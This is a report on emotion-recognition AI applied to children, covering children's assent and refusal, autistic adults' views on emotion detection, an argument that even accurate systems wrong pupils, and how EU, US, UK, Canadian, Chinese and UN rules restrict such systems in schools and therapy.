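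Refusing takes much less understanding than agreeing, if any, according to *Children and bioethics*. A five-year-old who doesn't want a camera watching can say so without knowing what a classifier is. Adults should therefore give a young child's refusal more weight than the same child's agreement. Norberg Wieslander and colleagues also stress that the absence of refusal is not assent, so pupils who sit quietly in front of a camera haven't agreed to it.

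Practice falls short even in research, which has ethics committees. In one study, parents reported that up to a third of school-aged children had no part in the decision to join a randomised trial. Behaviour analysis is the field that produced the therapy used in the Superpower Glass trial. *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis* cites a review in that field, which found 187 studies with assent procedures, only 28 of which described them in detail.

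### Refusal without speech

Children who don't speak can still refuse. In the Kenyan schools, some children cried, ran out of the classroom or would not enter the screening room. Canadian research guidelines, summarised in *A Tale of Two Capacities*, count signs of anxiety, embarrassment or acute stress as distress that may indicate refusal.

Some therapy studies make it easier for children to refuse. In *Promoting playfulness through a play-based occupational therapy intervention*, the plan is for the therapist to ask before every session whether the child wants to play, and to offer children who don't speak a written or picture choice of yes or no. *A randomised controlled feasibility trial of music-assisted language telehealth intervention* describes a trial with minimally verbal children aged two to five, in which staff judge assent from the child's behaviour and stop at once if the child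 becomes distressed.

Other researchers pause and then continue testing. *Overcoming hurdles to intervention studies with autistic children with profound communication difficulties* argues that all behaviour communicates something. Yet when children cried, shouted or became aggressive, the researchers offered a break, a toy, a video or a treat, and testing could often continue. They describe these moments as mostly fleeting, and some children may only have needed a rest. But a treat can also persuade a child who wants to stop to carry on, and an observer may not be able to tell these cases apart.

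A ceiling camera is even harder for a child to refuse than smart glasses or a headband, because the child can't take it off and may not notice it. A therapist could switch the camera on in front of the child, keep a cover within reach, and offer separate picture cards for the camera and the session.

Recognising refusal from a child's behaviour means judging what the child feels. Software that detected distress reliably might help a therapist notice that a child wants to stop, but it would have to monitor the child before it could detect the refusal.

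### When parent and child disagree

According to *Operationalization of assent for research participation in pre-adolescent children*, Canadian health authorities say a child under 16 may refuse to take part in research even if a parent has consented. *Children and bioethics* describes a narrow exception for children too young to assent, when the research offers an important direct health benefit they can't get elsewhere. Doctors override children more often in ordinary care, because children object to treatment they need.

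Emotion inference doesn't currently meet that test, because its benefits are unproven and a therapist can treat the child without it. A parent has good reason to worry when a 14-year-old becomes withdrawn, and to want to know why, but that doesn't justify overruling the teenager's refusal to be monitored.

A child may also want software that a parent doesn't, such as an app that helps teenagers track their moods. A parent's refusal usually protects the child's data with little loss to the child. It deserves less weight if the parent is causing the child's distress, because that parent has a reason to keep the child's feelings hidden.

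A child who agrees or refuses may be following someone else's wishes. Norberg Wieslander and colleagues note that children may feel pressure from parents or researchers to take part. In Kenya, older pupils who refused the health assessments often said their parents had told them to, though these parents had not formally withdrawn. Asking children in private would help to separate their own wishes from those of others.

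### Consent that a child cannot undo

A parent may agree to an emotion-recognition camera for a six-year-old who objects to it at 16. Noah Zon, a researcher on a project described in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Growing up with AI* (2023), warned that parents might consent to something their child can't undo. He said personal data is hard to remove from AI systems, and that children have privacy rights separate from their parents'.

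Under the Board's guidelines, withdrawing consent stops further use of the data, and the school or company must delete the data unless it has another lawful reason to keep it. But a teacher who spent a year believing a pupil was angry keeps that impression after the deletion. Golin worried that a profile might mark a child as "prone to tantrums" long after the tantrums had stopped.

A parent could therefore agree only to uses that the child can later reverse, such as a reading that the software deletes after each session. The Board also recommends renewing consent at intervals. For a child, each renewal could give more weight to the child's own answer.

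### Autistic people's views on detection

Few researchers have consulted the people whose feelings the software would estimate. For *You Feel Like You Kind of Walk Between the Two Worlds* (2022), Gillies-Walker, Ramzan and colleagues held eight focus groups in Scotland with 34 people: nine autistic adults, nine parents, 14 care workers and two college staff. The groups discussed technology that detects emotional states from bodily signals such as heart rate, rather than from faces.

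The autistic adults worried about consent, since some people might not want others to detect their internal state. One feared that a device would push its user towards an "ideal" state, an idea she said people had used against neurodiverse people. But several liked the thought of using one themselves. One man already checked his heart rate on his watch because he often didn't notice he was panicking until half an hour in.

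Parents and care workers mostly wanted the information for themselves. One worker described a man who can't say what is going through his head and who may look happy just before a meltdown. Knowing sooner that he was distressed would let staff reassure him or give him space. The workers also noted that a signal of distress wouldn't tell them what had caused it.

The autistic adults thought the technology might be more useful for people with more complex needs. One participant did not speak and took part by text chat, but the study can't show what people unable to join such a discussion would want.

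No published study seems to have asked schoolchildren whether they would accept emotion inference. The nearest evidence comes from Han and colleagues' survey of Australian university students and from the few Chinese pupils who spoke to journalists. Researchers could show schoolchildren similar videos of imagined systems and ask which feelings they would let a teacher see.

### Whether a perfectly accurate system would still wrong children

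Much of the case against emotion inference rests on its errors, so better software would weaken it. Another argument would survive even if the software never made a mistake:

1. Children have an interest in deciding who sees their feelings. Golin said that adults do children a disservice when feelings are "no longer yours to share when you choose to share them".
2. Pupils sometimes hide a feeling at school on purpose, for example by keeping a straight face after a bad mark.
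3. A perfectly accurate system would reveal hidden feelings too, or it would be wrong about these pupils. It would need more than a camera, since a well-hidden feeling may not show on the face.
4. The school has power over its pupils, who can't freely refuse.
5. Exposing what people chose to hide to an institution with power over them, without their free consent, wrongs them even if nothing bad follows.

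A teacher who secretly reads a pupil's diary wrongs the pupil, even if every word in it is true and the teacher never acts on it. By the same reasoning, a perfectly accurate emotion recognition system would still wrong these pupils, and greater accuracy would expose more of what they hide.

In *Teaching without emotions*, Kupiec defends the EU's ban on emotion inference in schools, arguing that it rests mainly on the imbalance of power between schools and pupils, which would remain even if the software were accurate. Kupiec is replying to some commentators who think the ban rests on the weakness of the science behind emotion recognition and would lose its basis if the technology improved.

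Teachers and therapists already read children's faces without wronging them, so inferring a child's feelings isn't always wrong. But a pupil can see a teacher looking and can usually hide a feeling, whereas no pupil could hide one from a perfect emotion recognition system. A teacher who does notice can also tactfully say nothing and leave no record. Software that only pointed out visible tears to the teacher, and stored nothing, would be much closer to ordinary attention and much easier to defend.

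Another reply is that some pupils are in danger. Most people accept that a counsellor may break a confidence to save a life, and a perfect system could alert staff only to pupils in immediate danger and discard every other reading unseen. The argument it answers has little force against that design, though pupils would have to trust the school to keep to it. But the reply does not justify current systems, which may raise several false alerts for each true one.

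The most serious reply is that a child who cannot speak may benefit from being understood. The child may be trying and failing to communicate a feeling, rather than choosing to hide it. A reliable tool could then help adults relieve pain or fear that nobody had noticed, and refusing to use it could be a failure of care.

A child who doesn't speak may want to keep some feelings private, as other children do. One mother in the focus groups described a daughter who hid her anxiety at school and let it out at home. A therapist could use an emotion reading to offer a child a choice, such as a break or a different activity, and stop using it if the child resisted. Therapists also usually have less power over children than schools do, so the argument supports limits in therapy but not a general ban.

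The argument is much stronger against a school that reads every pupil's emotions, because most of those pupils can speak for themselves and few can refuse. Its weakest point is the claim that exposing a child's feelings wrongs the child even when it does no harm. People who judge actions only by their consequences will reject this claim, so for them the case depends on how children are affected by knowing that they can't hide a feeling. Some pupils already hold back on monitored accounts, which suggests that some would confide less in adults, but nobody can test the effect of a perfect system.

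## What the law forbids and allows

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has barred companies and institutions from selling or using AI "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. One reason for the ban is the power schools have over their pupils. *Recital 44* of the Act also cites doubts about the science and the risk of discrimination.

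The fullest official explanation of the ban is the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published two days after the ban took effect. The Commission formally adopted the guidelines in July 2025, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). They do not bind the courts. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say, and it does not seem to have ruled on the article yet.

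### The ban, condition by condition

The ban applies only if a system meets every condition in the article. It applies to suppliers as well as schools, so a company may not sell an EU school a camera that reads pupils' emotions, and a school may not run one bought elsewhere. It also protects teachers, because a school is their workplace.

The ban applies only to software that infers an emotion, so detecting a visible movement is not enough. The Commission reads "emotion" broadly, and a supplier can't avoid the ban by calling anger an "angry attitude". The ban doesn't cover a program that counts how often a newsreader smiles, but it would cover one that her employer used to conclude that she is happy. By the same test, a school could use software that reports a child's dropped jaw, but not software that concludes the child is surprised.

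Monitoring attention is closer to the boundary between banned and permitted uses. The Commission's examples of banned uses include inferring pupils' interest and attention, and the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also lists attention monitoring in *Prohibited practices*. Yet a school may track where students look during an online exam to catch cheating, as long as the software infers no emotion. The "heads-up rate" at Nanjing University would be a hard case in Europe. Counting raised heads only detects a movement, but a school that treats the count as a measure of interest comes very close to the Commission's banned example.

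The inference must also be based on biometric data, which the AI Act defines as personal data produced by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission counts facial expressions, voice, posture, heartbeat, brain signals and the way a person types as such data. The ban would therefore cover the sensor headbands in Guangping. It would also cover Intel's classroom software with the camera switched off, if the software still inferred boredom from typing.

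Written text doesn't count as biometric data, so Article 5(1)(f) doesn't cover Gaggle and similar programs, although the best-documented harms from monitoring in schools come from them. Under this article, a European university that wanted to use the Moodle detector would have to drop its analysis of faces and voices but could keep its analysis of written answers.

"Education institutions" covers public and private schools, universities, vocational training and online teaching, for learners of any age, as well as admission tests. A pupil may choose to use an emotion-reading language app at home, but a school may not require pupils to use it. The Commission allows emotion recognition for practice, such as role-play for trainee actors or teachers, if the results can't affect anyone's marks or certificate.

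The medical exception is narrow. According to the European Commission, therapeutic use means using medical devices with a CE mark. The mark is the manufacturer's declaration that the device meets EU requirements, which an independent body checks first for riskier devices. Using emotion recognition to help students with autism can qualify, but using it to assess students' wellbeing, motivation or satisfaction with their lessons can't.

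Under the guidelines, the medical exception also does not cover systems that detect depression in schools, even though depression is a medical condition. The Commission may mean to allow the treatment of a particular patient but not the screening of a whole school. A supplier could argue in court that the Act's exception for "medical or safety reasons" contains no such limit.

The safety exception protects life and health, not property. Under either exception, the school must show that the use is strictly necessary, that no less intrusive method would work, and that it has limited how long the system runs and whom it covers. The Commission suggests getting a written expert opinion beforehand as one safeguard. The school may not use the data for anything else, so a head teacher who searched old "angry" labels after a fight would break the conditions even if the original use had been lawful.

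American aggression detectors show how hard the safety exception would be to use. In *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, describes microphones that some US schools installed to detect aggressive voices. When the news organisation ProPublica analysed one in 2019, cheering, loud laughter and coughing set it off. Preventing violence would fit the exception, but a school could hardly show that a device with so many false alarms was necessary. Some models could also store snippets of conversation indefinitely.

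### Where lawyers disagree

**Intentions.** The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers "emotions or intentions", while the ban mentions only emotions. It seems more likely that the ban will be read as covering intentions too. Recital 44 warns about systems that infer intentions, the Commission's guidelines refer to "emotions or intentions" when they explain the ban, and the Dutch data protection authority and Kupiec both read it as covering intentions. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, from the American think tank Future of Privacy Forum, concludes that the ban seems to leave out intentions, partly on the mistaken ground that Recital 44 doesn't mention them. The article's wording does support this narrower view.

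Whether the ban covers intentions matters for software that claims to detect, from voice or face, that a pupil is about to hit someone, cheat or attempt suicide. If it does, a school needs the safety exception to use such software. If it doesn't, the software is only high-risk, and schools may use it under conditions. For exams, Kupiec draws the line at claims about the pupil's purpose. Software may record that a pupil looked off-screen, but reporting a "likely intent" to do so would be an inference about the pupil's mind.

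**Mood, pain and fatigue.** The Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from emotion recognition, but it doesn't mention mood, and the Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether detecting mood is banned. The European Commission's later *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat a "mood monitor", a smartwatch that labels its wearer sad, curious or bored, as emotion recognition. A school would therefore be unlikely to avoid the ban by calling its labels moods.

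The same draft leaves a wider gap for fatigue detection, since it exempts a car system that tracks a driver's eyes, face and posture to detect drowsiness. A classroom camera could use those signals to label a pupil "tired", which this article would allow, or "bored", which it would forbid. Because tired and bored pupils can look alike, a supplier could sell a boredom detector as a fatigue detector. Kupiec argues that regulators should look at how a school actually relies on the output, including misuse that the supplier could have foreseen.

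The exclusion can also help children. A device that detected pain in a pupil who can't speak would fall outside the ban, but one that detected fear would need an exception. A carer may need both kinds of device when the child is crying.

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does. Under the GDPR, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. The Commission applies the AI Act's definition to the ban and the GDPR's definition to data protection. The Future of Privacy Forum points out a problem with this approach, since Recital 14 of the AI Act requires its definition to be read "in the light of" the GDPR's.

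If the ban used the narrow definition, which covers only data that can identify a person, a supplier could argue that the ban doesn't cover its software because it reads expressions without identifying anyone. This would exempt much of what lawmakers were trying to stop. The Act's own definition doesn't require identification, which favours the Commission's view. Even under the narrow definition, a supplier would have to show that the face features it stores couldn't identify pupils, and such features often can.

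**Secondary functions.** The Future of Privacy Forum also asks whether the ban covers software whose main purpose is something else, such as a meeting transcriber that also estimates emotions. The Commission's exam example suggests that it does, since eye tracking in that example is lawful unless the school also uses it to detect anxiety.

### Five cases

| System | Banned by Article 5(1)(f)? | Deciding point |
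|---|---|---|
| Engagement dashboard in a classroom | Yes | It infers interest from pupils' faces |
| Certified therapy device in a school | Probably not | Medical exception, for a pupil who needs it |
| Wellbeing monitor for a class | Yes, if it reads faces, voices or bodies | General wellbeing is not a medical reason |
| App in a private clinic | No | The clinic is not an education institution |
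| Talking toy in a nursery | Depends | Whether it analyses the voice, and whether the nursery counts as education |

Showing only a class average doesn't make an **engagement dashboard** lawful. The Commission exempts systems that measure the general noise or mood of a crowd without inferring individuals' emotions. But the 2026 draft counts a concert camera system as emotion recognition because it screens individuals to estimate the audience's mood. The Hanoi system also labels each face before it averages. Discarding the individual labels within a second would protect pupils' privacy but would not lift the ban.

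A **certified therapy device** could be a pair of glasses that helps an autistic pupil understand classmates' expressions. The European Commission mentions helping pupils understand others' emotions as a possible use. The glasses would read the faces of children who are not patients, so the school would have to prevent that data from being used for anything else. It would also have to explain why a computer program that teaches expressions without a camera would not be enough. That might be difficult with Superpower Glass, because its trial did not establish that it improved emotion recognition.

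A kind purpose does not exempt a **wellbeing monitor** from the ban. Kupiec rejects a general wellbeing dashboard for a class as a medical use, because medical use concerns preventing, diagnosing or treating illness in a particular person. A supplier might claim the safety exception by promising to prevent suicides, but monitoring every pupil all year would conflict with the limits on time and scale. Monitoring one pupil at known risk for a short period, on a clinician's written advice, would have a better chance of qualifying. The ban does not cover wellbeing questionnaires that pupils fill in.

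The clinic's app is outside the ban because the European Commission excludes medical practitioners' use of emotion recognition during an examination. But the app may also film the face of the therapist, who is at work. The clinic must try to avoid this and make sure that any such filming doesn't harm the therapist. If a manager used the readings to rate the therapist's warmth, the workplace part of the ban would apply.

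For the **talking toy**, the first question is whether it uses biometric data. A toy that replies to the words "I'm sad" probably doesn't if it turns the speech into text and analyses only the text, but a toy that judges sadness from the tone of voice does. Similarly, the 2026 draft treats AI companions as emotion recognition systems if they infer emotions from biometric data in voice or video calls.

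The other question is whether a nursery counts as an education institution. Kupiec includes nurseries, and the Commission sets no minimum age. But the Commission describes education institutions as normally accredited by an education authority and often able to issue certificates. That description fits a state nursery school better than a small private crèche. A toy used at home is outside the ban, unless it exploits children's age in a way likely to cause significant harm. The Bundesnetzagentur's example is a toy that encourages children to complete dangerous challenges.

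### What permitted systems must do

Emotion recognition systems that the ban does not cover still count as high-risk. Their suppliers will have to manage risks, test with suitable data, keep logs and make human oversight possible, and overseers must be able to recognise automation bias. The Act also requires suppliers to consider whether the system may harm people under 18 and to state its accuracy in the instructions. It sets no minimum accuracy, so a clinic may lawfully buy an inaccurate system if its supplier reports the accuracy honestly.

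These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, postponed them.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban in schools and workplaces |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that emotion recognition is in use |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for emotion recognition systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
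| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems meant for public authorities |

The duties for emotion recognition are delayed by 16 months, but products already on sale could be exempt for much longer. Unless they are meant for public authorities, high-risk systems that reach the market before the duties begin must comply only if their design later changes significantly. A private clinic could therefore use an older app for many years without its supplier ever meeting the new requirements. Retraining the app on children's faces might count as a significant change, which would discourage the supplier from making the fix that children most need. The ban, by contrast, covers older systems.

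AI can also be high-risk when it works as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a toy, according to *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), an article by the American law firm Wilson Sonsini. Software that makes a toy sound sympathetic is not obviously a safety component. But a toy that reads emotions from a child's voice would be high-risk anyway, as an emotion recognition system.

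Organisations that use emotion recognition are already required to tell everyone exposed to it, including children, no later than their first exposure. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) less than two weeks before this duty began to apply. According to the law firm Covington, organisations may inform people in writing, aloud or with icons. For a six-year-old, a spoken explanation would usually work better than a sign on the clinic door.

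A notice is much weaker than consent because nobody has to agree to it, and the Act doesn't require it to include the software's error rate. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* points out that a notice can't make a banned use legal, so a school can't get around the ban by putting up a sign. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for failing to give notice, and €35 million or 7% for breaking the ban.

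### Data protection law

The GDPR applies whether or not the AI Act permits a system. Even when the data aren't biometric under the GDPR's definition, a label such as "signs of depression" can be health data, which has special protection. A school or clinic must find a lawful basis for using the data before it starts, which is difficult partly because of the doubts about consent in schools.

The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate enough for their purpose. Kupiec argues that emotion labels can hardly meet this requirement, even where an exception allows them, because nobody can verify an inner feeling. A wrong label that leads to an unfair punishment can do as much damage as a wrong date or mark.

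A school could accurately record that software estimated sadness, without claiming that the child was sad. The British data protection regulator similarly advises organisations to mark AI predictions as guesses. But the record must still be good enough for its purpose. When four in five alerts are false, an alert may justify a friendly question, but it can't justify a referral or a punishment.

Organisations must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. Emotion inference on children would almost always require one, because it combines new technology, vulnerable people and scoring. The assessment must describe the processing, show why it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people and set out measures to address them. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the regulator before it starts processing.

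A proper assessment would make a school ask for figures that brochures leave out, such as how often the software gives no reading and how many alerts are false. One weakness is that the organisation that wants the system writes the assessment. In Sweden, the Skellefteå school board told the regulator that its attendance trial was safe, but the regulator found the board's assessment of the risks inadequate.

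### Enforcement so far

No regulator seems to have announced a penalty under the AI Act for emotion recognition in a school, although fines for breaking the Act's ban have been possible since August 2025. The ban may have deterred sales, or schools may be using systems that nobody has reported. Fines may also matter less to state schools than to suppliers, because each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

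In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints over software that analysed recorded customer calls, and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data rather than biometric data, and stressed the vulnerable position of employees. The case shows that a regulator can stop emotion inference under the GDPR alone, without settling the dispute over definitions.

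In schools, the closest cases involve facial recognition. One is the Swedish fine. In another, the British regulator reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Essex in 2024 for using pupils' faces to take canteen payments without first completing an impact assessment. In both cases the regulator could see what the system did. An emotion reader inside a learning platform would be harder to notice, since it can use a laptop camera that pupils already have switched on.

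### The United States

No US federal law specifically bans emotion inference in schools. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act covers commercial online services, including apps and connected toys, that collect data from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission amended the Act's rules in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rules now list voiceprints, gait patterns and face templates as personal information when they can identify someone. They also forbid companies from keeping children's data indefinitely and require separate parental consent for many disclosures to third parties.

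The Commission proposed covering any data derived from a child's voice, gait or face, which would have directly included emotion labels, but it dropped that wording. A label stored with a child's name may still be protected as information about an identified child. The rules also rely on parents' consent, so they limit what a toy company does with the labels but don't address whether the labels are accurate.

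In schools, the main federal law is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act. Parents may inspect their child's education records and ask the school to correct anything inaccurate or misleading. A family could use these rights to challenge a year of "angry" labels in a file, though it would be hard to prove what the child felt. A live display that stores nothing leaves no record for parents to inspect. Parents also can't sue under the law, which the Department of Education enforces.

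States have gone further. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025 forbids licensed therapists to let AI "detect emotions or mental states", make therapeutic decisions on its own or talk to clients as a therapist would. A violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. AI may still help with notes and appointments, but the client must agree in writing before it records or transcribes sessions.

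Illinois law is nearly the reverse of EU law, which allows emotion inference in clinics but not in schools. Illinois instead bans therapists from using it. The ban could even cover glasses that label the emotion on a parent's face during therapy, because its wording isn't limited to the client's emotions. It doesn't cover a parent who uses such glasses at home without a therapist, where there may be nobody to correct the glasses' errors.

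New York's education commissioner banned facial recognition in the state's schools in September 2023. The ban covers technology that identifies or verifies a person from the face, so it may not cover a camera that labels expressions without identifying anyone. The narrow definition of biometric data would leave the same gap in Europe.

EPIC asked the Dutch regulator to support a ban on emotion recognition in all settings, arguing that the systems don't work and would harm privacy even if they did. A total ban would be easier to enforce because there would be no exceptions to argue about, but it would also stop research on aids for children who can't speak.

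### Canada, the United Kingdom and China

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, PIPEDA, has no specific protection for children's data, biometric data or emotion data, according to Rosner and McStay, who interviewed regulators, scholars and child advocates and compared the law with the EU's rules and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. They also found it poorly suited to deterring harm from emotional AI. A bill to replace the law died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. PIPEDA mainly covers commercial activity, so public schools generally follow provincial laws, and a toy and a classroom camera can fall under different rules.

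The project also produced a privacy impact assessment module for emotional AI that children use, and guidelines for companies that develop or sell it. A general assessment form might cover only who can see the data, but one made for this technology can include questions about whether the software's categories suit children of that age or how a child could dispute a label. The module is voluntary, so its influence depends on buyers requiring it.

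The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the EU ban. Its version of the GDPR requires a lawful basis, accuracy and impact assessments. Under its children's code, online services, including connected toys, should switch off profiling by default unless they have a compelling reason not to. In 2022 the regulator warned organisations against relying on immature technology that analyses emotions, and said it had not yet seen any that complied with data protection law. A British school would therefore have to justify installing an engagement camera case by case, while a school in Ireland could not install one at all.

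China's Personal Information Protection Law treats all data about children under 14 as sensitive. To process it, organisations need a guardian's consent, a specific purpose and an impact assessment. Facial recognition rules that took effect in June 2025 add further limits, but they concern establishing a person's identity. No national rule appears to ban emotion inference in classrooms, and the government's action plan for AI in education encourages more analysis of pupils.

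In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules to protect users of AI companions from harm. The rules would require providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the product, and to step in when they detect extreme distress. This would reduce the risk that a chatbot fails to respond to a suicidal teenager, but users would have to accept emotional monitoring to use the service.

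### United Nations bodies

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child oversees the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which almost every country has ratified. In *General comment No. 25*, its 2021 guidance on the digital environment, the Committee asks states to prohibit practices that interfere with children's freedom of thought, and gives "emotional analytics or inference" as an example. It also asks them to ban the use of emotional analytics to market products to children.

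The Committee's concern goes further than EU law in one respect, because it isn't limited to schools or biometric data. Software that infers a child's feelings from typed messages could interfere with freedom of thought as much as software that uses a camera. But the Committee targets manipulation and interference, and a therapist who uses a tool with a child's agreement could argue that it involves neither.

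General comments guide the interpretation of the Convention but are not binding in themselves, and the Committee can't fine a government or a company. It periodically reviews each country's record and can ask what the country has done about emotion inference. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, so American children depend on the federal and state laws described above.
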